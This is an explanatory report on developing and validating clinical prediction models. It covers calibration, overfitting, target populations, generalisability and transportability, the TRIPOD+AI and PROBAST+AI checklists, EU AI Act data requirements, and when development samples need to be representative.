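# Target populations, representative samples and generalisability in the development of clinical prediction models

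## What is a clinical prediction model, and what does it mean for one to generalise?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's characteristics, such as age, symptoms or blood pressure, to estimate their risk of a health outcome. Researchers build it, by regression or machine learning, from the records of patients whose outcomes they already know. Clinicians then apply it to new patients, whose outcomes are not yet known. Whenever they do, they are judging that these patients are similar enough to the ones in the records.

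In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report more than 300 prediction models for cardiovascular disease, more than 400 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 for the prognosis of covid-19. Very few are in routine use, partly because samples are small, reporting is incomplete, and researchers often fail to test models in the populations and settings where clinicians would use them.

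A diagnostic model estimates the chance that a condition is present now. One example, T-MACS (Troponin-only Manchester Acute Coronary Syndromes), is for people who arrive at an emergency department with chest pain that might come from the heart. It combines the blood level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, with six yes-or-no findings, including visible sweating and vomiting with the pain. In the version that Body, Almashali and colleagues tested in *Diagnostic accuracy of the T-MACS decision aid*, a patient with none of the six findings and a troponin level of 9 nanograms per litre has an estimated risk just under 2%, low enough for the patient to be eligible for immediate discharge. If the same patient had also been vomiting, the estimate would be about 11%, and the suggested course would be repeat troponin tests on a ward.

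A prognostic model estimates the chance that something will happen later. QRISK, an example from *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022), estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next 10 years. Diagnosis and prognosis can overlap in a single model. The outcome in T-MACS includes both a heart attack found during the admission and any death, heart attack or procedure to restore blood flow to the heart within 30 days.

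### From a patient's characteristics to a risk

Many models for yes-or-no outcomes use logistic regression. The formula multiplies each characteristic by a weight, called a coefficient, and adds the results to a constant, called the intercept. It then converts that total, called the linear predictor, into a probability between 0 and 1.

Hughes, Riley and colleagues (2020), in *The Value of Preseason Screening for Injury Prediction*, published a model small enough to work by hand. It estimates the risk that a footballer at Manchester United will suffer a non-contact muscle injury of the lower body during the coming season, given his age and the number of such injuries he had in the previous three years:

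risk = 1 / (1 + exp(1.786 − 0.065 × age − 0.120 × previous injuries))

For a player aged 25 with two previous injuries, the expression inside exp( ) is 1.786 − 1.625 − 0.240, or −0.079. The exponential of −0.079 is 0.924, and 1 divided by 1.924 is 0.52, so his estimated risk is 52%. That is only a little above the club's average of about 44%, since players suffered such an injury in 138 of the 317 player-seasons that Hughes and colleagues studied.

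To check a model, we compare predicted risks with what later happened in a group of people. We can't check the 52% using this player alone, because he or she will either get injured or stay fit, and either outcome is compatible with a 52% risk.

### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not. The usual measure is the c statistic, or c-index. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

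Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of 100 people with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should go on to have the outcome. Two summary numbers are common:

- Calibration-in-the-large compares the average predicted risk with the overall frequency of the outcome. Its ideal value is 0, and it picks up a model that runs too high or too low across the board.
- The calibration slope concerns the spread of the predictions. To estimate it, as *External validation of clinical prediction models* explains, analysts fit a new logistic regression in the test data with the old model's linear predictor as the only input. The coefficient they obtain is the slope. Its ideal value is 1; below 1, the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

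Because the c statistic depends only on ranking, it cannot detect errors in the size of the risks. Halving every prediction would leave it unchanged but make the model badly calibrated. Calibration-in-the-large can also look good when the calibration slope is poor. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) applied a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack, developed on 2,188 patients in the western United States, to 38,642 other patients from the same research dataset. The c statistic (0.81) and calibration-in-the-large (0.019) were both respectable, but the slope was 0.72. Predictions up to about 15% matched the observed deaths well, but above 20% the model overestimated the risk. Most patients were at low risk, so this error had little effect on the average, but a doctor using the model to identify the sickest patients would have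 overestimated their risk.

### Overfitting and optimism

A model fitted to one set of records picks up real patterns but also some chance patterns specific to those records, a problem statisticians call overfitting. The chance patterns do not recur in new patients, so performance measured in the development data (apparent performance) tends to be better than performance in new patients from the same population. The difference is called optimism.

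The football model could easily have been overfitted, because Hughes and colleagues had 60 candidate predictors and only 138 injuries. They cut the list to ten before the analysis began, and a statistical selection procedure then removed all but age and previous injuries. The resulting model had a c-index of 0.641 in the data used to develop it.

To estimate the optimism they used bootstrapping, which imitates the drawing of fresh samples:

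1. Draw players' seasons at random from the original data, putting each back after drawing it, until the new sample is as large as the old.
2. Repeat the whole model-building procedure in the new sample, including the selection of predictors.
3. Measure the new model's performance in its own sample and again in the original data, and record the difference.
4. Do this many times (here 200) and subtract the average difference from the apparent performance.

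The c-index fell to 0.589 (95% confidence interval 0.528 to 0.651), and the lower end of that interval is close to chance. The calibration slope fell to 0.718 from 1, the value an ordinary logistic model always has in the data used to fit it.

Hughes and colleagues then multiplied both coefficients by 0.718 and re-estimated the intercept, a correction called shrinkage that is already included in the equation above. This changed the predicted risk from 32% to 35% for an 18-year-old with no previous injuries, and from 78% to 70% for a 33-year-old with four. Shrinkage makes predictions less extreme, which should improve calibration in new players. It cannot improve discrimination, because shrinking both coefficients by the same factor leaves the order of players' predicted risks unchanged. The developers recommended against using the model in practice or testing it elsewhere.

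Optimism can be much larger than this in small samples. Collins and colleagues drew repeated samples from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients and fitted models for death within 28 days, using four clinical predictors and ten noise variables. The c statistic was 0.815 in the full data. In the smaller samples, the smallest of which had 200 patients, the apparent c statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

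### From development to use

Sperrin and colleagues describe the traditional sequence for taking a model from development to use. Researchers develop the model and validate it internally by estimating its performance in the development population, either by resampling the development data, for example with bootstrapping, or by splitting them. They then validate it externally by applying it as specified, without refitting, to data not used in development and comparing its predictions with what happened. An impact study then examines whether using the model improves patients' health, which good predictions alone do not guarantee. If the results are favourable, a health service may put the model into use. The sequence is the same for regression and machine learning.

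Many papers on clinical prediction models do not report external validation. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, searched titles and abstracts for papers that develop or validate these models and found 33 from 2001 and 4,354 from 2025. Only 604 of the 2025 abstracts (13.9%) described an attempt at external validation. A keyword search is imprecise and can overcount such attempts. When Alpers and Westphal read 90 apparent external validations from 2021 in full, almost a fifth only discussed external validation as future work.

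*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that researchers should look at a model's performance across many places and over time, because a favourable result in one new place does not show that the model will work everywhere. How informative a validation is depends on whose data it used and who will receive the predictions.

### Sample, development population and target population

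The development sample is the set of patients whose records the researchers used to build the model. The development population is the population from which those patients came. The target population is the people for whom the model is intended, in a stated setting and moment of care.

In the football study, the development sample was 134 players, who contributed 317 seasons between 2013 and 2018. The development population was the club's male outfield players aged 16 to 40. The target population would have been close to the development population, apart from the passage of time, if the club's doctors had wanted the model for the next season's squad, but far wider if they had offered it to every professional club in England. Hughes and colleagues warned that their predictions might not apply to other types of club, where injury prevention and equipment could differ.

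Bootstrapping resamples the same 317 seasons, so the corrected c-index of 0.589 estimates how well the model would perform in more players like these. It gives no information about players at a different club. Collecting more records from the development population would reduce overfitting, because the sample would represent that population better, but it would not reduce a mismatch between that population and the target population.

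### Generalisability and transportability

Authors disagree on how to use the two words for success across that second gap, "generalisability" and "transportability". *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit definitions. It starts from an "over-arching population", a theoretical population whose members all share the same data-generating process, which means roughly that the same mechanism links characteristics to outcomes, and produces the records, for everyone in it. Generalisability means maintaining predictive performance in a target population that contains the development population as a non-random subset. Transportability means maintaining performance in a target population that has no overlap with the development population and belongs to a different over-arching population.

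Their example assumes that the UK has two overarching populations, hospital care and primary care, each with a consistent data-generating process nationwide. Researchers use local data to develop a model that predicts cardiovascular disease in adults in hospital in Manchester. They examine generalisability if they evaluate the model across all UK hospitals, of which Manchester's are a non-random part, and transportability if they evaluate it in people who visit primary care services. Ploddi and colleagues extend generalisability from geography to calendar time and to groups defined by ethnicity, sex, age or deprivation. In research on treatment effects, *Use of transportability methods for real-world evidence generation* similarly separates target populations that include the study population from those that overlap with it little or not at all.

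The example is simpler than most real cases. It assumes that all UK hospitals share one data-generating process, which is often in doubt. The definitions also don't cover every case. A London hospital might want to use the Manchester model only for its own patients. These patients do not overlap with the development population, which suggests transportability, but in the example they belong to the same over-arching population, which the definition of transportability rules out.

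Other authors define these terms differently. In an influential 1999 scheme, Justice and colleagues divided generalisability into reproducibility and transportability. *Assessment of reproducibility of cancer survival risk predictions across medical centers* describes reproducibility in this scheme as accuracy in new patients from the same population, and transportability as accuracy in patients from "a different but plausibly related population". *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide from 2024, still defines generalisability this way. Sperrin and colleagues instead use reproducibility and transportability for tests in one particular population, and reserve generalisability for performance across several populations and settings, each relevant to the model's intended use. The same study can therefore be labelled differently, as the Manchester model shows.

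| Where researchers test the Manchester model | Ploddi and colleagues | Sperrin and colleagues | Justice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patients at the same Manchester hospitals | outside both terms | reproducibility | reproducibility |
| Many hospitals across the UK | generalisability | generalisability | transportability |
| Primary care | transportability | transportability | transportability |

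This report uses Ploddi and colleagues' definitions, with one simplification so that they cover the London hospital. Generalisability means keeping predictive performance in a wider population that contains the development population. Transportability means keeping it in a population separate from the development population, whether or not the two share a data-generating process. Using the model in the London hospital is therefore a matter of transportability, while using it in every UK hospital, including Manchester's, is a matter of generalisability.

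## How should the target population be specified, and what do guidelines and regulators require?

Generalisability and transportability both describe how a target population relates to the development population, so developers have to define the target population before anyone can apply either term. *Developing clinical prediction models* includes this in the first of its 13 steps, before any choice of data. In that step, developers specify the people the model will make predictions for, the outcome, the healthcare setting, the intended users and the clinical decision the model will inform. These decisions then guide the choice of predictors and data.

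The guide's sample target populations are brief, for example "people with HIV in South Africa". Under that description, one team could build a model using data from hospital inpatients and another using data from people starting treatment at community clinics, and the two models could give the same person quite different risks.

### From "patients with chest pain" to a full specification

Suppose a team sets out to build a model for "patients with chest pain". General practice records full of strained muscles would fit that description, and so would the records of a coronary care unit. For a tool that does much the same job as T-MACS, the emergency department model described earlier, a fuller specification (invented for illustration) might read:

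> The target population is adults who arrive at an emergency department in England from 2027 onwards with chest pain that the examining doctor thinks could come from the heart, and whose first electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) does not show a heart attack that needs immediate treatment. When the first troponin result comes back, the model estimates the risk, under current care, of a heart attack at this visit or of death or a further heart attack within 30 days. Emergency doctors use the estimate to choose between discharge and repeat testing.

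Each detail excludes some data that the vague version would have let in.

| Detail | Data that no longer match |
|---|---|
| Adults whose pain could come from the heart | Records of confirmed heart attacks only; studies that left out people over 75 |
| No major heart attack on the first electrocardiogram | Datasets that include these patients and give no way to identify them |
| Emergency department | Records from general practice, cardiology clinics or wards |
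| First troponin result | Databases that keep only the highest troponin of the stay |
| Heart attack at the visit, or death or a further heart attack within 30 days | Hospital records that stop at discharge; registries of deaths alone |
| Care that such patients currently receive | Records from before a major change in treatment; trials in which everyone followed a special protocol |
| England, from 2027 | Data from other countries; records from before hospitals adopted the present troponin test |
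| Choice between discharge and repeat testing | Records only of patients whom doctors had already decided to admit |

A mismatch does not always make data useless, but the team would need an argument for using them.

Eligibility has to be based on what the doctor knows when the model would be used. Many hospital databases file patients under their final diagnosis. Searching one of these for the chest pain code would miss many of the people who had the outcome, because patients who turned out to have a heart attack would usually be coded for that instead.

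A model can use only predictors that are available when and where the prediction is made. *Developing clinical prediction models* gives the example of the VACS index 2.0, which predicts death from any cause in people with HIV. Some of its predictors, such as a liver fibrosis index, are not routinely available in many settings where HIV is common. The guide also cites a systematic review of prognostic models for multiple sclerosis, in which 44 of 75 models (59%) included predictors that were unlikely to be measured in primary care or standard hospital settings. Specifying the setting before fitting a model would have exposed this problem.

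The team needs to state the outcome's time horizon and how doctors will establish the outcome. In chest pain, doctors diagnose a heart attack partly from troponin, which is also one of the model's predictors, so some of the model's apparent accuracy could come from using the same blood test in both the predictors and the outcome. The invented specification leaves out procedures to restore blood flow to the heart, which are part of the T-MACS outcome. How often patients have these procedures depends on hospital policy as well as on how ill they are, so a model that predicts them is partly predicting what doctors will do.

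The specification excludes patients whose electrocardiogram already shows a major heart attack, because they go straight to treatment and the decision does not require a risk estimate. Including them would also inflate the model's c statistic, since they are easy to rank as higher risk than everyone else.

The development sample always comes from earlier years than the target population, because the model will be used on future patients. The team can only state how far back the records still resemble current practice, for example to the date when hospitals changed their troponin test. If the specification is too narrow, such as one hospital in one winter, almost no data will match it and almost nobody will be able to use the model. A detail is worth including if changing it would change the patients' risks, the available predictors or the decision.

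### Risk under current care and risk without treatment

Many patients receive treatment between the prediction and the outcome, and effective treatment lowers their risk. The records therefore reflect the risk under the care patients received at the time, but a doctor deciding whether to treat someone needs to know that person's risk without the treatment.

Suppose that patients of a certain kind have a 20% risk if untreated, that a drug halves the risk, and that 60% of them receive it, regardless of how ill they are. Then:

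risk under current care = 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10% = 14%

A well-calibrated model built from these patients' records would predict a risk of 14%. In a hospital that gives the drug to 90% of the same kind of patient, the risk is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 10%, or 11%, so the model would overestimate it. A doctor who used the 14% to decide whether a patient could do without the drug would underestimate the untreated risk, which is 20%.

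Doctors give more treatment to patients they think are at higher risk, which can completely hide the difference in risk between patients. If one group has an untreated risk of 30% and everyone in it receives a drug that halves that risk, while another group has an untreated risk of 15% and no one in it receives the drug, both groups end up with a 15% risk. A model built from their records would therefore predict the same risk for both. A doctor who withheld the drug from the first group because of that prediction would leave those patients with a 30% risk.

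The specification should therefore state which risk the decision requires. To plan how many beds a hospital will need, managers want the risk under current care. For decisions about preventive drugs, the risk without treatment is usually more relevant. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) mentions QR4, which predicts whether a person will have a cardiovascular event within 10 years and informs whether they should change their lifestyle or take drugs. People in the development data may start taking such drugs during those 10 years. Unless the developers account for this, the predictions will underestimate the risk without drugs, and the underestimate will be larger the more people start them.

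The chest-pain example combines diagnosis and prognosis. Treatment cannot change whether a patient was already having a heart attack on arrival, but it can change whether they die or have another one within 30 days. The specification defines risk "under the care that such patients currently receive", so a low estimate means that similar patients did well under usual care, which included keeping some of them in hospital. The estimate does not directly give the risk if all of them were sent home.

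To predict risk under current care, developers need records from places and years in which treatment resembled that of the target population. To predict untreated risk, they need to know who started treatment and when, and they have to make assumptions about what would have happened without it. Dropping treated patients from the data does not solve the problem, because doctors judged most of the remaining patients to be at low risk. In the two-group example, it would remove the entire first group, and developers could recover the 30% only with outside evidence, such as a trial showing that the drug halves the risk.

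### What TRIPOD+AI asks authors to report

TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline, a list of what authors should tell readers in a paper that develops or evaluates a prediction model. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, describe how they drew it up through two rounds of surveys, with 170 and 200 respondents, and a consensus meeting. It has 27 items, covers both regression and machine learning, and replaces a version from 2015. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (2024) adds short guidance on each item. Six items bear most directly on the target population:

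- **Item 1.** The title identifies the target population and the outcome.
- **Item 3b.** Authors describe the target population and the model's purpose in the care pathway, including its users. The guidance adds the decision that the model will support and the point in the pathway at which people will use it.
- **Item 5a.** Authors describe the sources of their data, separately for development and evaluation, with their reasons for using them and how representative they are.
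- **Item 6a.** Authors give the care setting and the number and location of the centres, with the country as a minimum.
- **Item 6b.** Authors give the eligibility criteria, including any limits such as an age range.
- **Item 14.** Authors describe anything they did to make the model fair, meaning that it does not discriminate against people by attributes such as age, sex or ethnicity. According to the guidance, researchers should try to show that the data contain representative groups of the target population. If the development data miss or underrepresent some groups, someone needs to evaluate the model in data that do represent them.

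The rest of the chest-pain specification falls under items 5b (dates), 6c (treatments) and 8a (outcome and time horizon).

Authors could complete most of this list without comparing the patients they studied with the patients the model is intended for. Item 3b covers the intended patients, while items 6a and 6b cover the patients in the study. Item 5a introduces the comparison, but only through the word "representativeness". The guidance is more explicit about data originally collected for another purpose. Authors who reuse such data should comment on how suitable and representative the data are for the intended population and context, particularly if they come from a different setting or country.

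For the chest-pain model, a helpful answer to item 5a would compare the age, sex, troponin results and outcome frequency of the development sample with the best available figures for everyone who arrives at English emergency departments with chest pain. Readers could not check a bare statement that the sample "was representative".

Other items in TRIPOD+AI call for direct comparisons, but between datasets. Under item 16, authors identify differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors. Under item 20c, those who evaluate a model compare the distribution of important variables in the two datasets. These comparisons inform readers about the target population only if one of the datasets represents it. Under item 26, authors discuss limitations such as a non-representative sample and their effect on generalisability.

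The guidance for item 6c distinguishes treatments that patients received before or at the start of follow-up from those they received between the prediction and the outcome. Authors should report both, and how they handled them, "if relevant". No item requires authors to state whether their model estimates risk under current care or risk without treatment, so a paper could list every drug the patients took and a doctor could still be unsure which of these risks the model estimates.

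Collins and colleagues point out that TRIPOD+AI does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model and is not a tool for appraising quality. Researchers who report that their sample matches the target population poorly have therefore still met the reporting requirement. The statement's glossary is stricter about evaluation data, which "should be representative" of the population in whom clinicians will use the model, than about development data, which are only "ideally" representative.

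### How PROBAST+AI judges participants and applicability

PROBAST+AI is for people appraising a model, such as systematic reviewers, guideline panels or a hospital considering adopting one. Moons and colleagues developed it through three survey rounds and a consensus meeting to replace PROBAST, a 2019 tool. One part has 16 signalling questions about how researchers developed the model, and the other has 18 about how researchers evaluated its performance. Assessors answer each question on a scale from "yes" to "no", or with "no information".

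Both parts open with the same three questions about participants and data sources:

- "Were appropriate data sources used?"
- "Was an appropriate study design used?"
- "Did the inclusions and exclusions of study participants result in a representative dataset?"

The assessor uses the answers to rate concern about quality as low, high or unclear for development, and to rate the risk of bias for evaluation. Moons and colleagues define bias as systematic error in an estimate of the model's true performance. An evaluation produces such an estimate, which can be too high or too low. Development produces the model itself, and they compare it to manufacturing a drug or a device. The product can be badly made, but it does not yet have a true performance that could be wrongly estimated.

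Suppose the chest-pain team had developed its model on patients already on cardiology wards. An assessor would probably have high concern about quality, because the data leave out everyone whom doctors sent home. If another team then tested the model on every eligible patient who arrived at several emergency departments, the choice of participants would carry a low risk of bias. A low c statistic in that test would be a trustworthy finding about a poorly developed model. Conversely, a model developed on emergency arrivals might be good, but a test on ward patients would be a poor guide to how it performs in the emergency department.

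Assessors rate applicability separately, by considering whether the participants, predictors and outcome match their own review question or intended use of the model. An emergency department might have low concern about the applicability of the chest-pain model, while a general practitioner would have high concern, because few patients in general practice have a troponin result and most have a much lower risk of a heart attack. A study can therefore score well on quality, because its data suited the developers' purpose, and badly on applicability.

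The question about a representative dataset is hard to answer when a paper doesn't state whom the model is for. An assessor could answer "no information", which Moons and colleagues reserve for reports that give too little information for a judgement. The assessor could instead infer the target population from the study's eligibility criteria, but then almost any sample will look representative, because those same criteria determined who could be in it.

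PROBAST+AI also leaves much to judgement. A "no" to one signalling question indicates a possible problem but does not automatically give the domain a high rating, and the tool sets no numerical limit on how far a sample may differ from the target population. Like TRIPOD+AI, it is based on agreement among experts. The surveys measured whether respondents thought an item belonged in the tool, so they do not show whether models from studies that satisfy the item predict better in practice.

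### How often studies meet these standards

*Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, a 2022 systematic review in oncology, assessed whether the data sources used to develop 152 models were appropriate. The reviewers judged them appropriate for 115 models (76%) and inappropriate for 19 (13%). The papers gave too little information to judge the other 18 (12%). The results were similar for 37 validation analyses, with 30 judged appropriate, two inappropriate and five unclear.

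The 76% probably overstates how many developers justified their data. The reviewers assessed the type of data source, with a cohort, a randomised trial and a nested case-control study as examples of acceptable types. A study could pass without naming a target population or showing that its patients resembled that population. The figure also covers only cancer models built with machine learning before TRIPOD+AI existed.

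Moons and colleagues draw on a wider set of reviews, which found that most studies of AI-based prediction models were poorly conducted and poorly reported. They attribute this to small samples, poor handling of missing data, failure to deal with overfitting and inadequate assessment of performance. None of these causes relates to who was in the data. The samples may have been mostly suitable, or the papers may have given reviewers too little information to judge them.

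### What regulators require

Journals and reviewers can apply TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI, but neither is legally binding. Regulators of prediction models sold as medical devices have made similar recommendations, which also do not bind manufacturers. In October 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency issued ten guiding principles of good machine learning practice. One is that study participants and datasets should represent the intended patient population, in characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity, and in sufficient numbers. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published its own version in January 2025. In the same month the FDA issued draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices explain in their marketing applications how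 their data represent the people on whom clinicians will use the device.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to train, validate and test them on data that are "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's intended purpose (European Commission, *Article 10*, current text as of 27 July 2026). The data must have appropriate statistical properties, including, where applicable, for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, to the extent that the intended purpose requires. For systems that do not involve training a model, these duties cover only the testing data.

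The intended purpose plays much the same role in the Act as the specification does in a research paper. A company that declares its product suitable for "adults with chest pain" must show that its data are sufficiently representative for that purpose, which is much harder than showing it for emergency arrivals with a first troponin result. The Article does not define "sufficiently". The Commission's plain-language summary, which is not legally binding, omits the word and calls for data that are "relevant, representative, and free of errors".

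According to the European Commission's *Article 42* page, systems trained and tested on data that reflect their intended setting are presumed to comply with the requirement about settings in Article 10(4). The presumption does not extend to Article 10(3), which requires data to be "sufficiently representative". A company that used data from Dutch emergency departments to build a tool for Dutch emergency departments would be presumed to meet the setting requirement, but it would still have to show that the patients in its data were representative enough.

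Technical standards could eventually make the duty more precise, because the Act presumes that systems conforming to official European standards meet the corresponding requirements. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026. One standard, on quality management systems, came out that month, and the rest were still in development.

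Not every clinical prediction model is a high-risk AI system. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, medical software is classed as high-risk mainly through existing product law. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a third-party conformity assessment. An equation in a journal article would not meet that test if nobody has marketed it or put it into service as a device.

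Article 10 does not yet apply to these devices. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, citing the delayed standards and the slow establishment of national authorities. The high-risk rules will now apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. They will apply to the high-risk uses listed separately in Annex III, which include systems for triaging emergency patients, from 2 December 2027.

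The duty could still become narrower for medical devices. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, wanted companies to meet the AI requirements through the existing device regulations alone, but acknowledged in May 2026 that lawmakers had not agreed to this. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), instead lets the Commission limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, including those in Article 10, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this will affect.

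## When must a development sample mirror the target population?

The word "representative" appears in both PROBAST+AI and the AI Act, but researchers use it in several senses, and a sample can be representative in one sense but not in another. In everyday use, the word suggests that a sample resembles the target population. Developing a prediction model requires only some of that resemblance, but it is hard to check whether a sample has the resemblance required.

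### What "representative" can mean

Rudolph, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *What does it mean to be "representative"?*, describe two senses in common use and propose a third:

- The sample is a random draw from the target population, so everyone in that population had the same chance of entering it.
- The sample resembles the target population in characteristics such as age and sex.
- The results carry over, meaning that what researchers estimate in the sample also holds in the target population.

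A random draw from a population matches it even in characteristics that nobody recorded, apart from chance differences. But no development sample is a random draw from its target population, because the sample always comes from earlier years. In *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, Sikorski, Gebharter and Osimani (2025) add that defining a representative sample as a random draw cannot apply at all when the sample comes from a different population. They also object that defining it by resemblance to the population leaves open which characteristics count. A sample might match the population in age and sex but not in smoking, while a mismatch in eye colour would not harm a heart model.

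Rudolph and colleagues divide the third sense in two. Results can carry over "in estimate", meaning the number is about the same in the target population, or only "in interpretation", meaning the general conclusion holds but the number may not. One of their examples is a trial of the antiviral drug molnupiravir in unvaccinated adults with covid-19. Within 29 days, 6.8% of those on the drug were hospitalised or died, compared with 9.7% of those on placebo. The drug would plausibly help other adults with recent infections too, but neither percentage would hold for vaccinated people, whom the trial excluded.

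A prediction model's risk estimates have to be accurate in the target population. If doctors discharge patients whose estimated risk is below 2%, it is not enough that the model correctly links raised troponin to higher risk.

Sikorski and colleagues object that this third definition gives researchers little guidance, since it states the goal without explaining how to tell whether a sample will meet it. That is fair, but Rudolph and colleagues do specify that the characteristics that matter are those that affect the outcome. If these are more or less common in the sample than in the target population, results within groups of people who share them may still apply to the target population. A sample that is 80% men could therefore give accurate risks for women, provided that it has enough women and that they have the same risks as similar women in the target population.

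### Rothman's case against representative samples

The best-known attack on representative sampling in epidemiology is *Why representativeness should be avoided*, by Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013). They accept that opinion polls and public-health applications may need representative samples, but argue that scientific studies should not aim for them. Immunologists, for example, deliberately choose very unusual hamsters rather than a representative sample, because the more alike the animals are, the easier it is to attribute a difference between treated and untreated animals to the treatment.

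Sikorski and colleagues think the argument fails to distinguish two purposes. Suppose a drug works much better in people who have two uncommon characteristics. A random sample would contain few such people, so researchers could estimate the drug's average effect in the population but would learn little about how the effect varies. If they recruited many people with those characteristics, they could study the variation, but they could estimate the average effect only if they knew how common the characteristics were in the population. The better sample therefore depends on whether researchers want to estimate the average effect or study how it varies.

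Unrepresentative samples can also bias estimates of relationships, as well as averages. *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* (Chiolero, 2026) discusses UK Biobank, whose more than 500,000 volunteers were healthier and better educated than the British population. When researchers reweighted the volunteers to match the people the study had set out to represent, they found that nearly all the associations they examined had been biased, and a few changed direction. Those were simple associations between pairs of demographic variables, which Rothman and colleagues would not treat as causal findings. But a second study found substantial differences in some genetic estimates of cause and effect.

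Even if Rothman and colleagues are right about causal research, prediction differs from it in two ways. The first is that a prediction model estimates absolute risk. Suppose smoking doubles the risk of a disease, from 1% to 2% in health-conscious volunteers and from 3% to 6% in the general population. A causal study of the volunteers would correctly find that smoking doubles the risk, but a prediction model developed in them would put the risk of a smoker from the general population at 2%, a third of the true figure.

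A predictor does not have to be a cause. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, give the example of yellow fingertips, which may predict gum disease because smokers are more likely to have both. A researcher studying causes might restrict the sample to non-smokers to remove that association. Someone building a prediction model would want to keep it, but yellow fingertips would predict little or nothing in a sample of non-smokers.

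The argument is partly right. Developers can recruit a higher proportion of certain kinds of patient than the target population contains, and often they should. Separating who is in a population from what happens to them helps show how far developers can take this.

### Case mix and risk

Let x stand for a patient's predictors and y for the outcome. The population can then be written as

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

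P(x) is the case mix, or how common each combination of predictor values is. P(y|x) is the risk among patients with a given combination. A prediction model estimates P(y|x), and P(x) does not appear in its formula. The sample's case mix can therefore differ from the target population's, as long as patients with the same predictor values have the same risk in both.

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, prove that a selected sample is enough to recover P(y|x), the risk of the outcome given the predictors, if and only if entry into the sample is unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same predictors. Otherwise, recovering these risks requires further assumptions or outside data.

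The size of the error is easiest to see in odds, which are a probability divided by its complement, so that a risk of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For patients with the same predictors, Bayes' theorem gives:

odds in the sample = odds in the population × (chance of entry for patients with the outcome ÷ chance of entry for patients without it)

Everything depends on the ratio in brackets.

| Entry into the sample depends on | The ratio | Effect on a logistic model |
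|---|---|---|
| Predictors only | 1 for every kind of patient | None, if the form of the model is right and the sample covers every kind of patient |
| Outcome only | The same for every kind of patient, but not 1 | Wrong intercept, right coefficients |
| Both, or an unrecorded cause of the outcome | Different for different kinds of patient | Wrong intercept and wrong coefficients |

The same reasoning applies when the development population is separate from the target population. Patients with the same predictor values must then have the same risk in both populations.

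### Selection on the predictors

Suppose a hospital recruits 60-year-olds to a study at twice the rate of 40-year-olds, but recruitment within each age group is unrelated to the outcome. The sample will be older than the target population, but the risk among its 40-year-olds will still be the same as among 40-year-olds in the target population.

*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) gives two conditions for a model to work despite such a mismatch. Patients with the same predictor values must have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations, and every combination of predictor values that occurs in the target population must be able to occur in the development data. If the form of the model is also right, ordinary fitting in the unadjusted sample is the most precise method available. *A causal viewpoint on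 prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that, under the same two conditions, a model that is perfectly calibrated in the development population stays perfectly calibrated when the case mix changes. The c statistic can still change, because it depends on how varied the patients are.

When the data do not cover everyone, the model has to extrapolate. Suppose that the true risk of some outcome is 2% at age 40, 4% at 50, 8% at 60 and 45% at 80, and that the sample stops at 60. Logistic regression with age as its only predictor fits a straight line to the log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

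| Age | True risk | Log odds | Prediction of a line fitted at 40 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% | −3.89 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 4% | −3.18 | 4.0% |
| 60 | 8% | −2.44 | 8.0% |
| 80 | 45% | −0.20 | 27% |

Between ages 40 and 60, the log odds rise by about 0.725 per decade, so a line fitted to that range predicts log odds of about −1.0 at age 80, a risk of 27%. The true risk is 45%. The team could not detect this error from the development data, because the line fits almost perfectly at every age they have. Bootstrapping would not reveal it either, since it only resamples people aged 40 to 60.

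If the sample also included 80-year-olds, in equal numbers with the other three ages, the best straight line would predict about 44% at age 80. It would then be slightly off elsewhere, predicting 9.6% instead of 8% at age 60 and 1.4% instead of 2% at age 40. Because a straight line cannot follow this curve, the best-fitting line depends on how many people of each age are in the sample. Case mix therefore affects a model that in theory does not depend on it. With enough 80-year-olds, the team could add a term for the curve, and the age distribution of the sample would no longer matter.

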